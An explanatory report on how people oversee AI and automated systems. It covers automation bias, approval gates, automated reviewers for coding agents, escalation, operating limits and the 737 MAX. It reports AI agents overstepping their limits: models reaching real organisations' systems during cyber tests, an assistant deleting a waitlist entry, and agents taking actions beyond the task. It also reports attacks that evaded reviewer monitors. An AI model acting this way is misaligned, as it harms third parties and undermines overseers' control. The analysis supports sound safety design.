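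The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms shown with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Training in AI use does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan had each completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Those whose AI advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those with error-free advice.

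Making reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's does not necessarily stop them from accepting its errors. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 48 participants, more than a third of them final-year medical students. Participants classified heart recordings as normal or abnormal while the AI's accuracy fell in four steps from 90% to zero. Their own accuracy with the AI fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them had to record an answer before seeing the AI's, and the accuracy of these unaided answers stayed about the same throughout. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, this half abandoned correct answers they had just recorded and finished with 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Before the researchers asked directly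 about changes, only 6 of the 48 participants reported noticing that the AI was getting worse.

People may keep trusting a faulty AI even when they see the results of their decisions. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had 105 doctors treat fictional patients whom an AI had labelled as either highly or barely responsive to a drug. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors saw the outcome after each of 60 patients, but they still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly responsive" patients and 56% of the others, and judged it more effective in the first group. Because they treated fewer of the "barely responsive" patients, they also saw less evidence that the label was wrong.

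AI advice can still help on balance. In Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 doctors answered 71% of dermatology questions correctly on their own and 83% after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. The AI led them to correct 110 wrong answers and to abandon 23 right ones. When the AI gave a wrong answer that its sources did not seem to support, the doctors kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. They did so in only 8 of 23 cases when a source did seem to support the wrong answer. These numbers are small, and the doctors themselves judged whether a source was supportive, but the results suggest that it is risky to let a system choose the evidence for its own proposals.

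Information from sources other than the AI itself works better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors in which one group saw only the AI's recommendations. Another group also saw the AI's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic light summarising three other models' ratings of each recommendation. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the trial can't separate the effects of the two additions.

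The size of the bias varies a good deal between tasks. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, found a frequency of only about 7%. Time pressure did not make the bias more common there, but it seemed to make people's errors more severe.

### Approval at speed: the Minab strike

Military targeting combines time pressure with irreversible actions. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The US military was using Maven, Palantir's AI-assisted targeting system. Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

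That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. This figure doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a particular target, because many people can review targets in parallel and planners may have chosen some long before.

The causes of the strike are disputed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an internal Pentagon review blame flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the school site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Retired US general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision. The Pentagon had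 not released its findings by late November, so outsiders cannot establish how much the AI contributed.

Even if Petraeus is right, a human decision may not be an effective check. A person who approves a target after looking at the same outdated image the system used adds no new information. Nobody has shown publicly whether that happened at Minab. US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The extra verification will help only if it uses newer or different data.

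### Automated reviewers

If people miss most of the dangerous requests, a company can have a second AI model review them instead. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, describes Claude Code's automated reviewer. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse. Nearly everything else goes to a first stage that answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. This stage flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A second stage reasons at more length about the flagged actions and releases most of the harmless ones, which reduces false alarms to 0.4%.

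The second stage also lets some dangerous actions through. Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of them, and the two stages together missed 17%, or about nine cases. Because the sample is small, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. This prevents the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision and keeps out commands an attacker has hidden in a document. But the reviewer may be unable to tell, for example, whether a job the agent is trying to cancel belongs to the user or to a colleague. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but treated a vague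 remark by the user as permission.

When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer one. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide. If the agent is running with nobody to ask, the program stops.

Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe a different design at Cursor, another maker of coding tools. Cursor's reviewer can open files, because whether a command to run a script is safe depends on what the script contains. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. Gomes and McPeak do not report a miss rate.

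An outside test produced much worse results than Anthropic's. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* that the automated reviewers in three coding agents, including Claude Code, approved 54% to 93% of actions that went beyond the task. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old experiment files without mentioning that colleagues' files must stay. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, so a reviewer could have been suspicious of these actions but could not have known the rules.

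When Yang and colleagues wrote the rules into the requests, miss rates fell to between 8% and 26%, and false alarms became rarer. Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not consistently help. Showing reviewers the results of the agent's earlier steps helped only when the rules were explicit, cutting misses from 9% to 2% in a common test. Explicit rules helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules in front of them, none proposed a forbidden action.

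A capable agent or an attacker may also find ways round any monitor. After Anthropic strengthened its reviewer, the reviewer still missed 7% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research had devised to defeat it.

As an illustration, an automated reviewer at the water plant that matched Anthropic's March figures would stop 2.9 of the 3.5 serious errors a year and raise about 140 false alarms. An operator who handled only the alarms would get one every two and a half days instead of 96 proposals a day, but 49 out of 50 alarms would be false. The other 0.6 serious errors a year would reach the water without anyone checking them.

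Claude Code now starts with automated review on for every subscription type, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). But Anthropic warned in March that the reviewer does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to check such changes themselves. This advice makes sense only if people review those changes far more carefully than the 1,053 testers did. How carefully they review depends largely on how often approval requests interrupt them and what those requests show.

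### Where to put the gates

Whether an action can be undone is a good guide to whether it should need human approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that people already consider this when deciding whether to approve a request, although they also click through familiar prompts when tired or rushed. At the water plant, small adjustments could proceed without approval because the operator can still correct them while the water is in the storage tank, but releasing a tank after an unusual dose would require approval.

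The operator could also approve a plan each morning that sets the day's range of doses. People are more likely to read and question 365 plans a year than 35,040 separate settings. The model would need further approval only to go outside the range. Suppose this happens 100 times a year, and these requests include 3 of the 3.5 serious errors. One request in 33 is then seriously wrong, instead of one in 10,000. If the operator misses 10% of these errors, 0.3 are approved and another 0.5 happen inside the approved range, which makes 0.8 a year. With a miss rate of 50%, the total is 2.0, still fewer than the 3.0 that result when the operator has to approve each dose and misses 86% of serious errors.

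The range has to be narrow enough to exclude most of the serious errors, because nobody reviews what happens inside it. A plan protects the plant only if separate software enforces it. Otherwise the model could depart from it gradually, through steps that each look acceptable, as in the case of the auditor's report.

Yan's experiment suggests that reducing the number of approval requests may not help much on its own. The operator also needs information that the model did not supply, such as a reading from a hand-held chlorine tester, and an explicit rule to check the proposal against. Both checks take time. If a hand test takes half an hour and the operator has only 15 minutes to decide, the operator has to guess, so the plant must be able to hold the water or keep to a safe dose until the result is ready. If the process can't wait that long, the plant needs an automatic limit instead of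 human approval.

Test faults help keep supervisors alert and can also show whether an approval gate works. With only 3.5 real errors a year at the plant, it would take many years to measure the operators' miss rate from experience. Fifty dangerous test proposals would give an estimate to within about 14 percentage points.

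## Systems that stop and ask for help

With escalation, the AI system itself picks which cases to hand to a person, whereas the designer of an approval gate decides in advance which actions a person must see. Escalation works only if the cases the system is unsure about are the ones it would get wrong, and if somebody is free to answer.

### Setting the threshold

For each decision, the system estimates how likely its proposed action is to be wrong. It asks for help if the estimate exceeds a threshold and otherwise acts. The estimate might come from the model's own probabilities, from disagreement between several models, or from how unusual the current inputs are.

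The threshold for asking depends on the cost of a question and the cost of an error. If a question takes up £5 of an operator's time and a wrong chlorine dose costs £500 on average, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error exceeds 5 ÷ 500, or 1%. The fictional water plant's average error rate is 0.5%, so its model would ask only about settings more than twice as risky as average.

Suppose the model asks about the settings it is least confident in, and the operator corrects every error among them. With invented but plausible numbers, the trade-off might look like this:

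| Share of settings handled alone | Questions per day | Wrong settings left per year | Error rate among settings handled alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 175 | 0.50% |
| 99% | 1 | 115 | 0.33% |
| 95% | 5 | 70 | 0.21% |
| 80% | 19 | 35 | 0.12% |

The first daily question prevents 60 errors a year, while going from 5 questions a day to 19 prevents only another 35. The share of questions that concern a wrong setting also falls, from about one in six at one question a day to one in 50 at 19 a day, and the operator may start approving without looking, as the testers of coding agents did.

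### Errors that never trigger a question

The 35 errors in the last row are the ones the model was confident about. The expected number of serious errors is only 3.5 a year, so all of them could be among those 35. A stricter threshold would have to send the operator almost everything to catch silent failures, such as a wrong dose caused by a drifting sensor.

Designers can add triggers that don't depend on the model's confidence. The plant's software could ask for help whenever two sensors disagree, or when the river is muddier than it ever was in the training data. But somebody has to think of each trigger in advance, and people can misjudge what will be difficult for an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of leading AI systems as "jagged" because the systems answer expert-level science questions but struggle with some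 apparently simpler tasks, such as counting the objects in an image.

### Conformal prediction

A model that reports 90% confidence may be right much less than 90% of the time. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that accounts for this by using examples that people have already solved to set a confidence threshold, based on how much confidence the model gave to each correct answer.

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied the method to robots that follow written instructions. In one example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. A language model lists four possible next steps, the software adds a fifth option, "not listed here", and the model gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.

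Before using the robot, the researchers collect calibration examples, which are similar situations where a person has marked the correct option. Each example gets a score:

*score = 1 − the model's confidence in the correct option*

A high score means that the model gave the right answer low confidence. With N examples and an acceptable failure rate of ε, the method sorts the scores from lowest to highest and picks the one at position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. For 99 examples and a 10% failure rate, that is the 90th score. If that score is 0.8, the robot treats every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 as plausible.

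If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55, the metal bowl 0.35 and the other three options 0.10 between them, two options pass and the robot asks which bowl the person meant. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.93, only one option passes and the robot goes ahead.

This works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th score, in which case the correct option is on the robot's list. This holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate, though a worse model produces longer lists and more questions. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the options labelled D and E, it still chose the right plan as often as required but needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the main model.

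The guarantee assumes that the helper always answers correctly, that the robot has identified the objects in front of it, and that it can physically do what it decides to do. The failure rate is also measured across all tasks, including those where a person helped. If the permitted failure rate is 15% and the robot asks for help in 67% of cases, every failure could occur in the 33% it handles alone. As many as 45% of its unaided decisions could then be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

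For the guarantee to hold, new cases must also resemble the calibration examples. A threshold calibrated on ordinary river water carries no guarantee during a flood. Even in a stable setting, each step a robot takes changes the situations it faces later. Ren and colleagues dealt with this by calibrating on whole sequences of steps, scoring each sequence by the model's lowest confidence in any correct step. They also used 400 examples and a stricter threshold, because an unlucky set of calibration examples could otherwise make the robot ask for help too rarely.

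### What the robots achieved

Ren and colleagues tested a mobile robot in an office kitchen. Without help, it chose the right plan in 62% of trials and completed the task in 51%. When it could ask for help, which it did in 67% of trials, these figures rose to 87% and 76%. The assumption about physical ability matters because the robot met the 85% target in choosing plans but not in completing tasks.

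A robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, which were only partly stated. Its success rate rose from 38% to 74% when it could ask for help, but it needed help at least once in 92% of trials. With a simpler method of setting the threshold for asking, tuned to choose equally good plans, the arm needed help in every trial.

These language models date from 2023, so the results are a weak guide to how often a robot would need help today. Many newer robot models turn camera images directly into movements and never produce a list of options. *SAFE* (Gu and colleagues, 2025) adapted the approach to such models by training a small detector on their internal signals. The detector estimates during the task whether the robot will fail, and conformal prediction sets the threshold for raising an alarm.

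### When software agents ask

Coding agents provide much more data on how often an AI system asks for help in everyday work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) included a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that it can to some extent detect when it is likely to make a mistake.

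Most of the questions had little to do with danger. The agent offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of the stops, asked the user to clarify a vague request in 13%, and asked for approval before an action in only 11%. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Some of those interruptions presumably replaced a question the agent should have asked.

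As users gained experience, they more often let the agent run with full automatic approval, from about 20% of sessions among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction, and the default settings at the time steered new users towards approving each action.

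The study can't show whether the agent asked at the right moments, because it did not measure how often the agent went wrong without asking. Claude itself classified the sessions, which came from one company's product and were overwhelmingly software work. Unlike a programmer, who can test a program before releasing it, a water plant operator can't do a trial run of a chlorine dose.

### Remote helpers for driverless cars

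Driverless cars ask for help from people who may be thousands of kilometres away. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote helpers work. Waymo replied that a car sends its helpers a question when it meets something ambiguous, and that they do not watch the cars continuously. A helper might suggest a path round an obstacle, but the car remains in control and can reject the advice. An answer takes seconds on average, and the car has usually resolved the question itself by then.

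Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, also limits its helpers to advice and says that a truck will make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway, if nobody responds. Tesla's reply, by contrast, says that its helpers may, as a last resort, take direct control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h).

Connection delay matters more when a person controls the car directly than when they only give it advice. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the companies that gave figures reported average one-way delays of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's was 150 milliseconds for helpers in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines. Research suggests that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a limit for advice. When a car only needs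 advice, the seconds a person takes to read the question and answer it matter more than the connection delay.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. They also all said that a vehicle would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a counterexample. A Waymo car correctly asked for help, but then relied on the helper's incorrect information and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

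### How many machines one person can help

Waymo had about 70 remote helpers on duty at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars (Waymo, 2026), or about one for every 43 cars, although the cars are not all on the road at once. About half of the helpers work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Robotics researchers estimate the largest number of machines that one person can manage, called the fan-out, with a simple formula:

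*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

Neglect time is how long a machine can work before it needs attention, and interaction time is how long the person then spends on it. If a car drives for 59 minutes and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out, or number of cars one person can supervise, is 59 ÷ 1 + 1 = 60.

That number assumes that the cars take turns. Real requests arrive at random, so some come while the helper is busy. Suppose that each car sends one request an hour on average, and that requests take one minute on average but vary in length. In the standard model of such a queue, the mean wait before the helper starts on a request is

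*mean wait = average handling time × share of time busy ÷ share of time free*

With 30 cars, the helper is busy half the time and the mean wait is 1 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 minute. With 54 cars, the helper is busy 90% of the time and the mean wait rises to 1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 minutes. In the model, requests keep coming at the same rate however many cars are already waiting, so it exaggerates the longest queues. Still, a company that used only the fan-out formula to staff its control room would leave its cars waiting far too long.

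Sharing helpers solves most of this problem. If 70 helpers answer requests from a common queue, each can be busy 90% of the time and the mean wait is still under 3 seconds, because a helper is nearly always about to become free. This calculation assumes that the cars need help independently of one another. If 800 cars needed help at the same moment, 70 helpers who took a minute over each request would need more than 11 minutes to reach the last one.

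### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a helper to confirm that it is safe to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog.

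In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) explained that a car with such a question waits at the junction until a helper answers. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual number and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The cars ended over 96% of these stops by driving on. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the backlog.

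*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city warns that its records were not designed to measure the effect of driverless cars, and that this effect is hard to separate from that of the blackout itself. According to the county's transport authority (SFCTA, 2026), staff had to move at least 63 of the cars by hand.

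Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Waiting a few seconds for a second opinion is sensible for a single car, but when hundreds of cars sent the same request, a queue formed and the waiting cars became obstacles. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so helpers might have needed to free particular cars first. That is difficult when the system handles each car's request separately.

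Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark traffic lights, which should let it react sooner. A Waymo director explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that the company can also tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars no longer need to ask at each dark junction. The cars therefore cross more dark junctions without asking for confirmation, so Waymo is accepting a somewhat higher risk of error at each one to avoid blocking the streets.

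A flood could create the same problem at the water plant. If muddy water made the model uncertain about every setting, the operator would get 96 questions a day during an emergency. The software should therefore detect that the questions have a common cause and ask for one decision, such as whether to switch to a dosing plan for floods.

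## Limits on which actions the system can take

An operating limit blocks any action outside its bounds, however confident the AI system is. Unlike supervision, approval and escalation, it does not depend on a person noticing a problem or answering a question in time.

Designers usually start from least privilege, the rule that a system should have only the permissions its task requires. Nobody can predict which permission an error-prone system will misuse, so every unnecessary one adds risk. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies in 2026, gives the example of an organisation that lets an agent write anywhere in its computers' file systems so that it can install security updates. Someone outside the IT department asks the agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs.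 An agent that could write only to the folders that updates change could not have deleted them.

### Access, commands and expiry

Read-only access is the tightest limit. A model with read-only access to the water plant can forecast demand and recommend a dose, but it cannot change a setting. The plant can enforce this in its programmable logic controller (PLC), the small industrial computer that runs the pumps and valves. *Secure PLC Coding Practices* (2021), a list of recommendations from control engineers, suggests reserving separate blocks of the controller's memory for reading and writing, so that the controller can reject unauthorised changes from outside. A data diode enforces the limit more strictly, using a cable link with a light transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the other, so no command can travel back whatever the software does.

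A read-only system can still cause harm if people act on its output. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

A list of permitted commands restricts the system to named actions. A warehouse robot's controller might accept "move", "lift", "lower" and "charge" and reject everything else, including a command to change the robot's own speed limit. Listing what is allowed is safer than listing what is forbidden, because if the designer forgets an entry, the system lacks a useful function rather than gaining a dangerous one. But the list achieves little if one of its commands is very broad, such as "set valve position", which covers everything from fully closed to fully open.

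Permission can also expire. Suppose a maintenance system has to open a drain valve to flush a pipe. The operator grants permission for 30 minutes, after which the controller rejects the command. This works only if the controller checks the permission every time the system sends a command. ASD describes systems that check once, at start-up, and then keep acting on an approval that no longer applies. Timers in a controller can technically take any value, as Wypior notes in *The Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices. Part 7*, so the controller should check that a new value is reasonable before accepting it. The designer must also decide what happens to a valve that is open when the time runs out. If the system also loses permission to close the valve, it could stay open and cause a flood.

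### Values, rates and running totals

In February 2021, officials in Oldsmar, Florida, reported that someone had raised the lye setting at the town's water plant from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator saw the change and reversed it. Peterson (2021) writes in *Its Out Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices* that checking that values were within a valid range would certainly have prevented the attack. The FBI later could not confirm that an intruder was responsible, but a maximum value works equally well against an intruder, a typing error or a faulty model.

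Many plants set the permitted range for a value on the operator's screen. Instrumentation Tools' *#8 PLC Best Practices* recommends checking the value again in the controller, which can substitute a safe default or raise an alarm. This second check is essential when an AI model sends its settings straight to the controller, because those settings bypass the screen.

Suppose the fictional water plant's controller accepts chlorine doses between 0.8 and 4.0 milligrams per litre. The range must include the high doses needed during a muddy flood, so it is wide for an ordinary day, when the right dose is about 1.8. A drifting sensor could then lead the model to double the ordinary dose without reaching the maximum.

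The plant therefore adds a limit on the rate of change, and no adjustment may alter the dose by more than 10%. This buys time. In the hour between two of the operator's checks, the dose can rise by at most 46%. But the increases compound, and after eight of them the dose has more than doubled:

1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14

At one adjustment every 15 minutes, that takes two hours. Each step obeys the rate limit, and the final dose of 3.86 milligrams is still below the maximum. To prevent this, the plant needs a limit on cumulative change. In the last column of this table, the controller also keeps the dose within 20% of the last value a person approved.

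| Time | Adjustments | Highest dose with the range and the 10% limit | Highest dose with the cumulative limit as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 30 minutes | 2 | 2.18 | 2.16 |
| 1 hour | 4 | 2.64 | 2.16 |
| 2 hours | 8 | 3.86 | 2.16 |
| 4 hours | 16 | 4.00 | 2.16 |

A cumulative limit must be measured from a fixed value set by a person. If the rule were "no more than 20% a day", measured from each morning's dose, the model could double the dose in four days (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). The controller should also keep the running total itself. Instrumentation Tools points out that an operator's screen totalling the flow through a water tank can miss values if it restarts. If a restart reset the plant's count to zero, the model could use its full allowance again.

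Some limits are physical, and no software error can raise them. A plant can fit a pump that is too small to deliver a dangerous dose, or draw the chemical from a "day tank" that holds only about one day's supply, so that a runaway pump eventually runs dry.

### Places and operating conditions

Geographic boundaries keep a machine inside an area where its designers have assessed the risks. A driverless tractor might use satellite positioning to stay inside a field. If it travels at 3 metres per second, takes 1 second to react and needs 2 metres to brake, it covers 5 metres before it stops. Its measured position may be wrong by up to 1 metre, so the software must trigger the stop at least 6 metres before the edge of the field.

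A machine's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is supposed to work. For a driverless shuttle, it might be mapped roads with a limit of 40 km/h, in daylight and without snow. Leaving the domain can be hard to prevent, because fog can arrive while the shuttle is moving. The shuttle then needs to end the trip safely, for example by slowing down and parking, and to start doing so before visibility becomes too poor.

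Speed limits show how such conditions translate into numbers. Or's warehouse robot, which could rely on only 0.8 metres of clearance, needed 0.95 metres to stop from 1.2 metres per second. At 1.0 metre per second it needs

1.0 × 0.25 + 1.0² ÷ (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.76 metres,

so it would stop in time. But suppose that the lower limit applied only in aisles where the robot's map showed an obstacle. The map was out of date and showed a clear aisle, so the limit would not have applied when the robot needed it. A limit that depends on conditions is only as reliable as the information about those conditions. Applying the lower speed everywhere avoids the problem, but makes the robot a sixth slower in every aisle.

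CISA advises buyers of industrial equipment to specify when the equipment's AI features can be switched on or off, and to leave that control with the operator. An operator may know about conditions that no sensor measures, such as repairs in progress.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

A developer can write "never raise the dose by more than 10%" in a language model's prompt. As with the email assistant, this makes a larger increase less likely but does not rule it out, because the instruction is only part of the input from which the model calculates its output. A limit in the controller applies after the model has produced its output. The controller compares the proposed increase with the limit, so a 30% increase fails the check however the model arrived at it.

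The same applies to rules that exist only as a policy or convention. In August 2026 an AI assistant booked gym classes in Australia further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. ASD (2026) lists poorly enforced boundaries among the factors that make such behaviour more likely. If the booking system had rejected dates outside the permitted period, the assistant could not have made those bookings, however it interpreted the request.

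In a more serious case, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests, according to an assessment the company published in September 2026. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, and everyone assumed this was true, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts defined which systems were part of the exercise. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the target was legitimate, partly because it could reach the company's systems.

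Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they pursued the task recklessly and discounted evidence that they were on the real internet. It also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

Stating the boundary more clearly might not have been enough. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing to about 30% of the time. The models may behave differently outside a simulation, but 30% is far too high to rely on the instruction alone. Engineers should also test an enforced boundary from the inside before they depend on it. At the water plant, they could disconnect the pump, send the controller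 a dose of 5 milligrams and confirm that it rejects the value.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people, after an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. MCAS was conventional automation that followed rules written by engineers, not AI. Its history shows that limits can fail even when a system's behaviour within them is completely predictable.

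MCAS operated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Boeing 737 MAX Report*, the original design could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed, when both the g-force and the angle were unusually high. In March 2016, after test pilots found the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing allowed MCAS to act at those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

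MCAS had a limit on how far it could move the stabiliser in each activation, but no limit on the total movement. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), explains that MCAS moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount regardless of the stabiliser's current position. If the sensor still indicated a steep angle, MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilot released the switch that adjusted the stabiliser. It also read only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors, so a single faulty sensor could start the whole sequence.

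Boeing relied on pilots to stop repeated MCAS movements from adding up. It concluded that several false activations were no worse than one because it assumed the crew would return the stabiliser to a balanced position after each, according to an international review quoted in Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019). Indonesia's accident investigators, KNKT, found that Boeing had also assumed the crew would respond correctly within three seconds. But in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. In 2016 a Boeing engineer wrote that a pilot could counter MCAS and still gradually end up with the aircraft far out of balance, but did not think this was a safety issue.

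On 29 October 2018, MCAS activated more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610 because a replacement sensor was misaligned by about 21 degrees. The pilots countered it, but not fully enough each time, and the force they needed on the control column eventually exceeded 100 pounds (about 45 kg), above the regulatory limit of 75 pounds. All 189 people on board died. Recovery was possible, since the crew of the aircraft's previous flight had the same fault, switched off the stabiliser's electric motor and landed safely. But KNKT found that many alerts obscured the problem for flight 610's crew, who did not know that MCAS existed. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, also after a faulty angle reading, and 157 people died.

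Boeing had already built a more restricted MCAS for a military tanker, the KC-46. According to the House Transportation Committee, that version compared at least two sensors, acted once per activation with limited power, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the controls. On the 737 MAX, pulling back did not stop MCAS. The FAA required changes to all three limits that had failed.

| Limit | At the time of the crashes | After the redesign |
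|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed to act | One angle sensor | Both sensors, with protection against a false reading from one |
| Repetition | Could act again after five seconds | Once, until the angle has returned to a low value |
| Total movement | A fixed amount each time, from wherever the stabiliser was | Stops while the pilot still has enough control of the nose |

The last of these is a cumulative limit based on what the pilot can still correct. This is better than a fixed number of degrees because a movement that is harmless from one starting position can be fatal from another.

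### Choosing a limit

Engineers derive limits from a hazard analysis, which works backwards from the harm. ASD recommends one such method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, for AI agents. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as illness from the town's water, and the conditions that could lead to them, such as too much or too little chlorine. They then ask how each command could create those conditions. An increase in the chlorine dose could be too large, fail to happen when the river turns muddy, come too late, or continue for too long. The analysts derive a constraint from each answer and check which part of the plant enforces it.

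Suppose the analysis finds that doses above 5 milligrams per litre are unsafe and that the pump can deliver up to 15% more than its setting. The setting must then stay below about 4.3 milligrams per litre (5 ÷ 1.15), and the plant might choose 4.0 to leave a margin.

The severity rating analysts give a failure also determines how thoroughly they examine it. Boeing classed an unintended MCAS activation as "major", one step below "hazardous", based on simulator tests in which the stabiliser never moved the full 2.5 degrees. KNKT found that this rating exempted the failure from more rigorous analysis, which could have revealed the danger of relying on one sensor.

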